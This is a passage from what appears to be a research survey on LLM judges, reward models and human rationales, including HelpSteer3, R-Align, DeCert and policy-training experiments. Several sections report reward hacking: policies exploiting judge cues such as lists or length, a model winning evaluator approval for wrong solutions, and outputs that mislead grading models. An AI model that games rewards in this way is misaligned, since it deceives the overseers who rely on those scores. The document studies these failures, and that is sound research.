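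The creative-writing set includes only the 207 of 350 comparisons (59%) on which all three annotators agreed. Assuming each annotator picked one of the two texts, pairs of annotators agreed on average about 73% of the time across all 350 comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Some of these 207 comparisons are also less subjective than "creative writing" suggests. In one pair of popular-science articles, the losing article wrongly describes Oz, a device, as a professor and cites the wrong journal.

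The high agreement on HelpSteer3's labels also comes after filtering. Wang and colleagues, who built the dataset, suspected that the comparisons they dropped were too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. Comparisons that averaged out to a tie stayed in the published data, but the team did not train reward models on them. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset, suggests how much quality control can matter. Its weighted kappa for agreement on helpfulness was 0.465 at first and 0.706 after reviewers had checked the annotations. Those annotators rated single answers, so the figures don't carry over directly to preferences.

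How strongly annotators prefer an answer may even depend on which company manages them. HelpSteer3's annotators most often called one answer "better" for general, science and code requests. A different company managed the work for requests in languages other than English, and those scores clustered around a tie. The researchers suspect that the companies trained annotators differently, though those requests may also have been easier.

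Agreement on reasons is harder to measure. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract principles such as accuracy or clarity from annotators' longer comments on answers in HelpSteer3. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned a similar one. About 100,000 of the 1.2 million principles passed this and the other filters, and the agreement requirement removed by far the most.

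The annotators didn't necessarily disagree about the rest. One person can mention a missing unit and another a slow opening without contradicting each other, and the team deliberately made the filter strict. The principles that survived are also very general. More than half are single words, and the most frequent words are "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance". This is partly because the method asked for general principles, but two annotators who both mention accuracy may have different errors in mind.

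The best models recover only about 40% of the human reasons, and Wang and colleagues conclude in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that language models are not yet reliable substitutes for people here. But people tend to notice different things, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the pooled reasons one person would recover. In the *Continuum* example, the merged list has four points, each found in only one annotator's published comments. One annotator supplied two points and the other two supplied one each, so on average each supplied a third of the list. A new annotator might do worse, because the list wouldn't be drawn from their own comments. One example proves little, but a score of 0.4 could be close to what a person would get.

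Research on a simpler task also finds that people can give the same label for different reasons. In natural language inference, people decide whether a premise supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had the same five annotators judge statements against a text and then against an image. It compared 850 pairs of explanations, from 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 234 pairs, the annotator kept both the label and the reason. In another 157, the annotator kept the label but changed the reason. Those 157 make up 40% of the pairs with an unchanged label and a clear explanation. The rate is probably lower for ordinary items, because the study selected items where disagreement had shifted and new evidence naturally brings new reasons.

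*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that each annotator has their own way of reasoning. Annotators who reasoned alike were likely to choose the same label, but a shared label was a weaker sign that they had reasoned alike. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats these habits as something a model can learn, not as noise. If the habits are stable, merging three people's comments into one reference may produce an argument that none of them would have made.

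### Reasons that people give after choosing

People often don't know why they prefer one thing to another, which makes human reasons a weaker standard. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

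Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), object that position may have affected the choice only indirectly. Someone who inspects the row from left to right may come to favour the last pair, and can then honestly report that it seemed the best made. The report would leave out why that pair seemed best but would still describe the impression that led to the choice.

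Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people's explanations more directly in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of these switches. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for their real choices.

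Petitmengin and colleagues later repeated the procedure in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), with a trained interviewer who helped some participants describe how they had chosen. Those participants detected 80% of the switches. People may therefore have better access to their reasons than their answers to a quick question suggest, but the people who label preference datasets are rarely interviewed.

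Asking for reasons can also change the preference itself. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.11 for students who first had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam. The experiment was small, and treating the experts' ranking as correct is debatable when the question is what someone enjoys.

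Wang and colleagues argue the opposite about preference data, that having to give reasons makes annotators evaluate more carefully and so improves the labels. Both views could be true, for different tasks. A programmer who has to name the fault in a piece of code must look for one, but a student who has to explain the taste of jam may settle on whatever is easiest to put into words. Judging a poem is probably closer to the second case.

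There may be a similar gap between choices and explanations in preference data. Earlier research found that style and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) substantially influence both human and model judgments. Yet in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of the annotators' justifications mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy. The researchers see this as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance worked. But the figures would look the same if style still influenced annotators and they had learned not to mention it. A better test would be to change only the style of an answer and check whether annotators' choices change.

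### What a human reference rationale records

HelpSteer3's guidelines prescribe the form of a justification. The first sentence must state which answer is better and by how much. The whole text is usually one or two sentences long, without vague remarks or phrases such as "I think that". The result publicly defends a choice but doesn't show how the annotator made it. The annotator may still have chosen carefully, because the guidelines also have annotators rate each answer separately for correctness, clarity and other qualities.

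Even the length limit affects which reasons people record. Justifications averaged 483 characters in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which had no limit, and 215 in HelpSteer3, which did. Words connected with correctness appeared in 67.7% of the *HelpSteer2-Preference* justifications and 49.4% of those in HelpSteer3. The later annotators probably cared about correctness just as much but had less room to discuss it. So an annotator may have had a reason that the reference doesn't mention.

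Language models then edit the record. For example, when Wang and colleagues prepared the creative-writing references, Gemini 3 Flash removed the remark that the writing in one film review "flows naturally", because the remark gave no specific examples. But that natural flow may have been why someone liked the review.

An edited justification can still be a good reference for a factual comparison. If an annotator writes that an answer recommends a software option that doesn't exist, anyone can check that claim, and the fault is real whether or not it caused the annotator's choice. When the comparison is between poems, there is often nothing similar to check, and the reference shows only what someone thought worth saying.

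### The argument from agreement among strong models

Lai and colleagues argue in *R-Align* that reasons for preferences are objective enough to score against a reference. They accept that a reference can lack a valid reason but think this matters little in practice, because strong models come close to the references. They take this convergence to mean that good preference data has an objective enough logic behind it.

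One argument for this view is that many comparisons that look like matters of taste are decided by a checkable fault, as with the article that described a device as a professor. If such a fault exists, capable models should tend to find it.

However, the models may have learned the same habits from similar data, and the way Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references also matters. For HelpSteer3, it was instructed to write as a single all-knowing judge and, when annotators disagreed, to side with the one who reported an objective error over one who expressed a preference about tone or style. This removed much of the subjectivity before anyone measured whether models converged.

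The argument also leaves out the comparisons where models disagree with people. On PPE-Preference, where people's choices are the only standard, the thinking version of GPT-5 picked the preferred answer 64.7% of the time. The check on its reasons counts only those cases, and 93.1% of them passed. So GPT-5 usually gave the expected reasons when it agreed with people, but it disagreed with them on more than a third of the comparisons. If objective reasons determined these preferences and strong models could find them, we would expect the models to predict the preferences better, unless many of the labels are mistakes.

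Convergence is also strongest where answers are easiest to check. GPT-5's reasons failed less than a third as often on RewardBench 2 as on HelpSteer3.

Strong models nearly always pass this check on HelpSteer3 but recover only 40% of the human reasons from the same dataset. Lai and colleagues pass a rationale if it names the main factors in the reference, while rationale consistency counts every point that any annotator raised. Both results would make sense if a comparison often has one main reason that most careful readers notice and several smaller ones that only some of them notice. This would support scoring judges on the main reason, at least for factual comparisons, but not on a complete list.

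### More than one sound rationale

Sun and colleagues point out that a rationale can be valid without matching a reference, and can resemble the reference while relying on unsupported claims. Their method, DeCert, instead requires only that a rationale's claims be true, cover the important issues and support the verdict. By this standard, two annotators can give different reasons for the same choice without either being wrong, which fits the evidence on how people explain their choices.

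Sound reasons can support opposite verdicts. Suppose one condolence letter is warmer and another intrudes less on the reader's grief. Both claims may be true, and each is a good reason to prefer that letter. Checking the facts can't settle which letter is better, so someone has to decide how much warmth and restraint matter.

DeCert settles such conflicts with fixed weights from rubrics that a language model generated. None of its criteria covers tone, so a judge would have to present warmth as clarity or completeness. DeCert also excludes any comparison in which its analyser finds no verifiable issue. These limits are sensible for a training method, but DeCert therefore has little to offer on the comparisons where it is least clear that correct reasons exist.

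### Reasons that are correct under a stated policy

Chen and colleagues take another position in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, where they define the correct verdict y*(x, c) as a function of the item x and a criterion c. Making a sentence more formal leaves the correct verdict unchanged if the criterion is whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, but can change it if the criterion is tone. On this view, the question of which poem is better has no correct answer until someone specifies a criterion, such as strictness of metre. A judge can then give correct or incorrect reasons for its verdict.

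Wang and colleagues make a similar case in *RLBFF*. They observe that the most popular comment in some online forums is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct. A model trained on the votes alone doesn't learn which quality people voted for. Wang and colleagues therefore train judges to decide whether an answer satisfies a named principle, which users can choose.

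HelpSteer3's guidelines show how a policy can make one reason better than another. They compare two answers to the question of who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. One correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England but gets both details right. Under the guidelines, annotators should prefer the first because the user asked who won. A judge that chose the second because it had fewer errors would have counted the errors correctly but applied the wrong standard.

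A policy can also create reasons that no one would otherwise find convincing. When two answers seem equally good, the guidelines tell annotators to slightly prefer the shorter one. "Answer A is shorter" is then a correct reason for the verdict, but only because the rule exists.

People don't always keep to the policy either. Under the guidelines, length should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, yet Wang and colleagues found words related to length or detail in 31.2% of justifications. Some of these are probably legitimate, since "detailed" can mean that an answer is complete. A more basic objection is that reasons can be correct under a bad policy. If a judge faithfully applies a rubric that puts obedience above safety, as in the earlier example from *RubricBench*, its reasons are correct by that rubric.

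### Predicting how people divide

The last position is that, for matters of taste, we should drop the requirement for correct reasons and assess a judge only on how well it predicts people's verdicts. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* describes a line of research that treats disagreement as information and trains models on the whole distribution of labels. If 60% of readers prefer letter A, a good judge should report 60%. It could then write a rationale to help its readers, for instance explaining that people who value warmth tend to choose A and people who value restraint tend to choose B.

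A verdict-only reward teaches something else. Let q be the share of people who prefer A, and p the probability that the judge chooses A. The chance that its verdict matches that of a randomly chosen person is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

With q at 0.6, the average reward is 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest when p is 1. A judge that always chooses A earns 0.60, while one that chooses A 60% of the time earns only 0.52. Training on this reward therefore pushes the judge to be certain about a question on which people are divided, and it will probably write a rationale that favors one side. If the judge instead states a probability and is penalized by the squared error, its best strategy is to state q.

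This position is appealing because it requires only what the data can supply. But *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* and *Agree, Disagree, Explain* both point out that a distribution of verdicts shows little about why people disagree. The distribution is also the wrong standard for facts. If most annotators were in a hurry and preferred the answer with the invented investigation, a judge could predict their verdicts perfectly and still be wrong about the episode.

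### Two reasons under four standards

The positions differ most on true reasons that seem irrelevant. In the earlier example of the failed presentation, the judge prefers the sympathetic answer for its bulleted list, while the reference reason is its empathy. The table compares this with an invented rationale for the *Continuum* comparison. There the judge correctly chooses answer 1 but claims that answer 2 names the wrong episode, although both answers name the same one.

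| Standard | "It uses a bulleted list" | "Answer 2 names the wrong episode" |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a reference | error, because the reference cites empathy | error, because the fault was the invented plot |
| Is sound and supports the verdict | true, but weak support | error, because the claim is false |
| Follows a stated policy | depends on the policy | error under any policy that requires accuracy |
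| Predicts people's verdicts | no error | no error in the verdict, but it misleads readers |

Under HelpSteer3's own policy, the bulleted list would count as a minor reason, because the policy favors readable formatting but ranks it below helpfulness and correctness. Under a policy written for emotional support, the same reason would probably count as a serious lapse. DeCert would give the list some credit for clarity, and might give no more credit to the reference's own reason, since empathy isn't among its criteria.

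The false claim about the episode is a defect under every standard, if only because it misinforms the reader. A developer can therefore penalise false reasons without deciding which position is right. To penalise a true reason for not being the expected one, the developer also needs to argue that the expected reason is better. That argument is usually easy to make for a factual error, but for a poem or a letter of condolence the developer has to choose a policy and state it.

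## What the judge's reasons change in the model it trains

The policy model usually receives a reward calculated from the verdict and never reads the rationale. Two judges that always chose the same answers would give the same rewards, even if one explained its choices well and the other badly.

Judges that score the same on a fixed test can disagree about the answers a policy writes later. Suppose one judge always prefers the answer with a bulleted list, and that answer is better in 75% of the test pairs. Another judge reads the content, makes some mistakes, and is also right 75% of the time. During training, the first judge rewards any answer for having a list, so the policy soon adds lists to everything. Its reward rises whether or not its answers improve. Once good and bad answers all have lists, the first judge does no better than chance at choosing between them. The second judge is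 harder to exploit if its mistakes don't follow an equally simple pattern.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists length, formatting and agreement with the user among the cues that reward models pick up. The harm from rewarding the wrong things is easiest to see on problems with known answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards from an evaluator that answered questions about its solutions. Late in long training runs, the model's accuracy dropped sharply while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to get a "yes" from the evaluator for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the problems prevented this drop.

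Bad reasons can be a sign of such a cue, but they don't cause the harm. The judges described earlier all write "Response B is more detailed". The one that based its verdict on a factual error it didn't mention would still reward accuracy, while the one that really chooses the more detailed answer would teach the policy to pad.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Lai and colleagues tested whether judges with poor reasons train worse policies. Each run started from Qwen3-8B. The judge compared the policy's answer to each request with a fixed answer from another model, and the policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 if not. To limit how far the policy could exploit a judge's preference for length, an answer also earned −1 if it was longer than the fixed one by more than 60% for short answers or 40% for long ones.

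One pair of runs compared RRM-32B with an untrained Qwen3-14B as the judge. The judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of the three benchmarks, but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had failing rationales, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got worse on tests of its own abilities, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

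Lai and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to exploit the cues behind RRM-32B's poor reasons. This is plausible, but they don't identify a cue or show that the policy began to produce more of it. The two judges also differ in size, starting model and training data. Lai and colleagues could have run a simple check by counting lists, headings and stock phrases in the policy's answers at each stage.

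The other runs allow a closer comparison because they include copies of the same judge trained with different rewards. The table gives each judge's fidelity score on HelpSteer3 (how often its verdict and rationale were both right) and the average scores of the policy it trained. Rules or programs can check the answers in five of the policy tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions. Language models grade the other three, which cover conversation and general requests.

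| Judge | Judge's fidelity score | Policy, five checkable tests | Policy, three model-graded tests | Policy, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 39.5 | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 40.4 | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 47.8 | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 44.5 | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
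| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 40.1 | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 54.0 | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

At both sizes, the policy trained with the judge rewarded for its reasons scored just over 2 points higher than the policy trained with the verdict-only copy. Better accuracy on the three benchmarks can't explain this difference for the smaller judges, because their verdicts were almost equally accurate on all three. It might explain the difference for the larger judges, since R-Align also raised their accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.9 points.

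All six policies did worse on the checkable tests than the model they started from. Their overall gains come entirely from the tests that models grade. The R-Align judges reduced the losses by 1.7 points for the smaller judge and 1.2 for the larger, so part of their advantage doesn't depend on a model's grading. However, the policy trained with the smaller R-Align judge scored 26.9 on precise instructions, compared with 30.3 with the verdict-only copy and 32.0 before training.

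The comparison with untrained judges fits the theory less well. Verdict-only training lowered the larger judge's fidelity score on every benchmark, yet the average of the policy it trained rose slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4. The smaller judge's fidelity score rose on two of three benchmarks, but its policy's average fell from 58.1 to 57.6. Both changes in the policy averages are small enough to be chance, but the larger judge still trained a policy about as good as before, even though its reasons had clearly deteriorated.

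### A correlation from seven judges

Lai and colleagues also calculated how well judges' benchmark scores predicted the average performance of their policies. Across seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B, the correlation on HelpSteer3 was 0.947 for the fidelity score and 0.366 for accuracy. The gap was similar on RewardBench 2 (0.924 against 0.382) and PPE-Preference (0.963 against 0.220). They conclude that the correctness of a judge's reasons predicts its usefulness far better than the correctness of its verdicts.

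Much of this gap comes from RRM-32B, a judge with ordinary accuracy but a very low fidelity score, which trained a poor policy. The published figures imply that this policy averaged about 55. Without RRM-32B, the correlations on HelpSteer3 are 0.90 for the fidelity score and 0.81 for accuracy. On the other two benchmarks, they are 0.81 and 0.93 for the fidelity score, and 0.66 and 0.65 for accuracy. The fidelity score is still the better predictor, but accuracy no longer looks almost useless.

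Seven judges is also a very small sample. By the usual formula, a measured correlation of 0.947 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.68 to 0.99, and a measured correlation of 0.366 is compatible with one from −0.53 to 0.88. These ranges are too narrow because the formula assumes the judges are independent, but six of them come from two starting models, and Lai and colleagues trained four of them.

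Across the six judges in the table, the fidelity score correlates at 0.84 with the policy's results on the model-graded tests but at only 0.32 with its results on the checkable ones. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales behind the fidelity score. If the models that grade conversation favor the same kinds of answers as Gemini, a judge that has learned Gemini's reasons will train policies that score well with those graders without necessarily being more useful to people.

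### Creative writing and general requests

The other two teams that rewarded agreement with human reasons also trained policies with their judges. Both tested them on Arena Hard v2, in which a language model compares a policy's answers to demanding requests with another model's.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues briefly trained a 30-billion-parameter base model to follow instructions. They then trained one copy of it with the judge rewarded only for its verdicts and another with the judge rewarded for both its verdicts and its reasons.

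| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.61% | 41.12% |
| Trained with the verdict-only judge | 19.10% | 62.00% |
| Trained with the judge rewarded for reasons | 21.22% | 69.08% |

The 7-point difference on creative writing is well outside the reported margins of error. On hard prompts, the intervals overlap (17.5% to 20.9% for the verdict-only judge and 19.6% to 23.4% for the other judge). These margins of error don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

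Wang and colleagues attribute the creative-writing result to the constraints in such requests, which often set a word limit or list elements the text must include. A judge that doesn't check these is easy to exploit. This fits the earlier advertisement example, in which o3-mini took a heading as evidence that the slogans were short enough. The explanation would be more convincing if the researchers had counted how often each policy's texts broke the stated limits.

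The judge rewarded for reasons was also more accurate, by about 4 points on average over RM-Bench and JudgeBench. On the chat part of RM-Bench, perhaps the closest to Arena Hard's requests, it scored 74.9%, compared with 68.7% for the other judge. Rewarding reasons may well have caused this improvement. If so, the reasons helped the policy by improving the judge's choices, and a developer could have seen the difference by measuring accuracy alone.

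In RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with their judge and another with the verdict-only control, then asked four leading models which copy gave better answers.

| Grader | RM-NLHF policy preferred | Verdict-only policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.70% | 34.40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.96% | 37.67% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.47% | 43.98% |
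| Kimi K2.5 | 47.19% | 41.58% |
| Average | 52.33% | 39.41% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. All four graders favoured the same policy, but its lead ranged from 5 to 23 points, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the grader. The RM-NLHF policy wrote shorter answers than the other, so extra length can't explain the preference. The judge was again somewhat more accurate than its control, so this experiment can't separate the effect of better reasons from that of better verdicts either.

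To separate the effect of a judge's reasons from the effect of its accuracy, a developer could save several checkpoints of each judge and choose two with equal accuracy but reasons of different quality. The developer would train a policy with each, have people label pairs of the new answers, and measure both judges' accuracy on those pairs. If the judge with worse reasons had become less accurate on its own policy's answers, that would be direct evidence of the mechanism Lai and colleagues propose.

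### Learning a teacher's reasoning and its mistakes

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, controlled more of the experiment. They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. It gave about 164,000 answers scores from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores. gpt-oss-120b later graded the policies trained using those judges.

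Some judges were first trained to imitate the teacher's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning on the score. Others had only reinforcement learning, with a reward that did not depend on their reasoning. The two versions of the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the teacher almost equally well on a fixed test, scoring 85.9 and 85.1, where 100 is perfect agreement.

Judges trained only with reinforcement gave their policies ever higher rewards while the teacher's scores for those policies got worse. Policies trained with judges that had imitated the teacher's reasoning eventually earned high scores from the teacher too. A judge's agreement with the teacher on the fixed test did not predict how well the teacher would score its policies. A larger judge that wrote no reasons but used rubrics from the teacher agreed with the teacher even more closely, at 89.7, yet the teacher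 scored its policies poorly.

However, the high scores came from outputs that misled the grading models, and one of these policies also scored well on Arena Hard v2. Learning the teacher's reasoning made the small judges better substitutes for the teacher, but apparently also gave them the teacher's weaknesses. This is also a reason for caution about the Arena Hard results above, since a high score from a model grader is weak evidence of a policy's quality until people have read a sample of its answers.

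### Rewards from judges that give no reasons, or give them afterwards

In the RM-NLHF paper's own comparison, scalar models, which write no reasons, did better than generative judges of similar size. This suggests that written reasons aren't essential to a good reward. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, using the corrected figure of 63.4% for the smaller RM-NLHF judge.

| Judge | Writes reasons | Average accuracy |
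|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | no | 68.7% |
| URM, 8B | no | 67.7% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | no | 65.7% |
| RM-NLHF, 7B | yes | 63.4% |
| RRM, 7B | yes | 59.0% |
| RM-R1, 7B | yes | 57.6% |
| RM-NLHF, 32B | yes | 73.0% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | no | 71.8% |

The small generative judges started from a different model than the scalar ones, so the reasons alone don't explain the gap. At larger sizes, the best generative judge outperformed the scalar ones. The figures also measure only verdicts, and the team did not train a policy with any of the scalar models. Still, these results give little reason to prefer a judge that explains its verdicts if a developer has a small computing budget and needs only a reward.

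*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critique helps a policy when it comes before the verdict. Prompted judges decided whether an answer to a medical or scientific question met each criterion in a given rubric. A judge wrote a critique and then a verdict, a verdict and then a critique, or only a verdict. Across 16 comparisons, covering two judges, two small policies and four test sets, verdict then critique was best or joint best in 12. The other two formats were each best or joint best in 3.

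Most of this result comes from the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With it, the verdict-first version was best or joint best in all eight comparisons. On one science test, the policy scored 0.346 with the verdict first and 0.302 with the critique first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. With the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, the differences were mostly small.

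This explanation is incomplete, because verdict first also beat verdict only in seven of the eight comparisons with the weaker judge and tied in the other. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct doesn't write a thinking trace, so its critique can't have influenced a verdict that came before it. The difference must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance, which may also explain some of the gap between critique first and verdict first.

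Critiques written after the verdict also agreed with it more often, in seven of eight settings. We would expect this if the judge writes its critique to fit a verdict it has already given, but these critiques did not appear to harm the policies. The 16 comparisons used prompted judges, fixed criteria and policies of under 2 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger policies or for trained judges that compare whole answers.

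In the same paper, the scale of the verdicts affected policies as well as the judge's reasons. Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 gave better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, without consistently making the judgments more accurate. Finer scores produce fewer ties, so GRPO can train the policy on more differences.

### When another model or a person uses the critique

The quality of a judge's reasons matters more directly when someone acts on them. RM-NLHF tested this by having judges criticise two answers and asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to write an improved one, guided only by the critiques. RM-NLHF's own judge picked the two answers in every case, so the two conditions differed mainly in their critiques.

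| Test | Original model | Revised with verdict-only critiques | Revised with RM-NLHF critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 62.92% | 67.01% | 68.40% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 77.13% | 82.32% | 87.20% |
| Arena Hard v2 | 3.39% | 6.55% | 7.03% |

The RM-NLHF critiques led to better results on all three tests, though the difference on HumanEval+ was only eight of 164 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro is much stronger than the model that wrote the original answers, and it may have fixed mistakes that no critique mentioned. Having Gemini revise the answers with no critique, or with one from a different problem, would show how much the critiques contributed.

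Zhang and colleagues had the original model revise its answer after one round of feedback. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The judge had consulted the rubric before choosing up to three improvements from a fixed list, then wrote its feedback without the rubric, so some of the gain may come from hints about what the rubric rewards. Feedback from Qwen3-30B-A3B helped more than feedback from gpt-oss-20b every time.

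When a critique is used to revise an answer, it has to be true and useful, but it need not be the reason for the judge's verdict. If a judge prefers answer B for its layout and then correctly reports that answer A miscounts the months, an editor can still fix the count. But if the judge invents a fault, the editor may change something that was right.

To correct a single verdict, a person auditing a judge needs claims they can check against the answers. To predict how the judge will treat the policy's next thousand answers, they also need to know what its verdicts depend on. None of these policy experiments measured whether better rationales help people with either task. A suitable study would give auditors a mix of right and wrong verdicts and record how many of the wrong ones they caught. The verdicts would come with rationales from a judge trained only on verdicts, rationales from a judge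 rewarded for its reasons, or no rationales.

An audit might have helped with RRM-32B, because its rationales showed signs that the policy it trained would deteriorate, while its accuracy did not. More than half of the rationales for its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 missed what had decided the comparison. A developer could have noticed this by reading a few dozen of them before training the policy. Such an audit may be less reliable for a judge that has learned to write its reasons for a grader.
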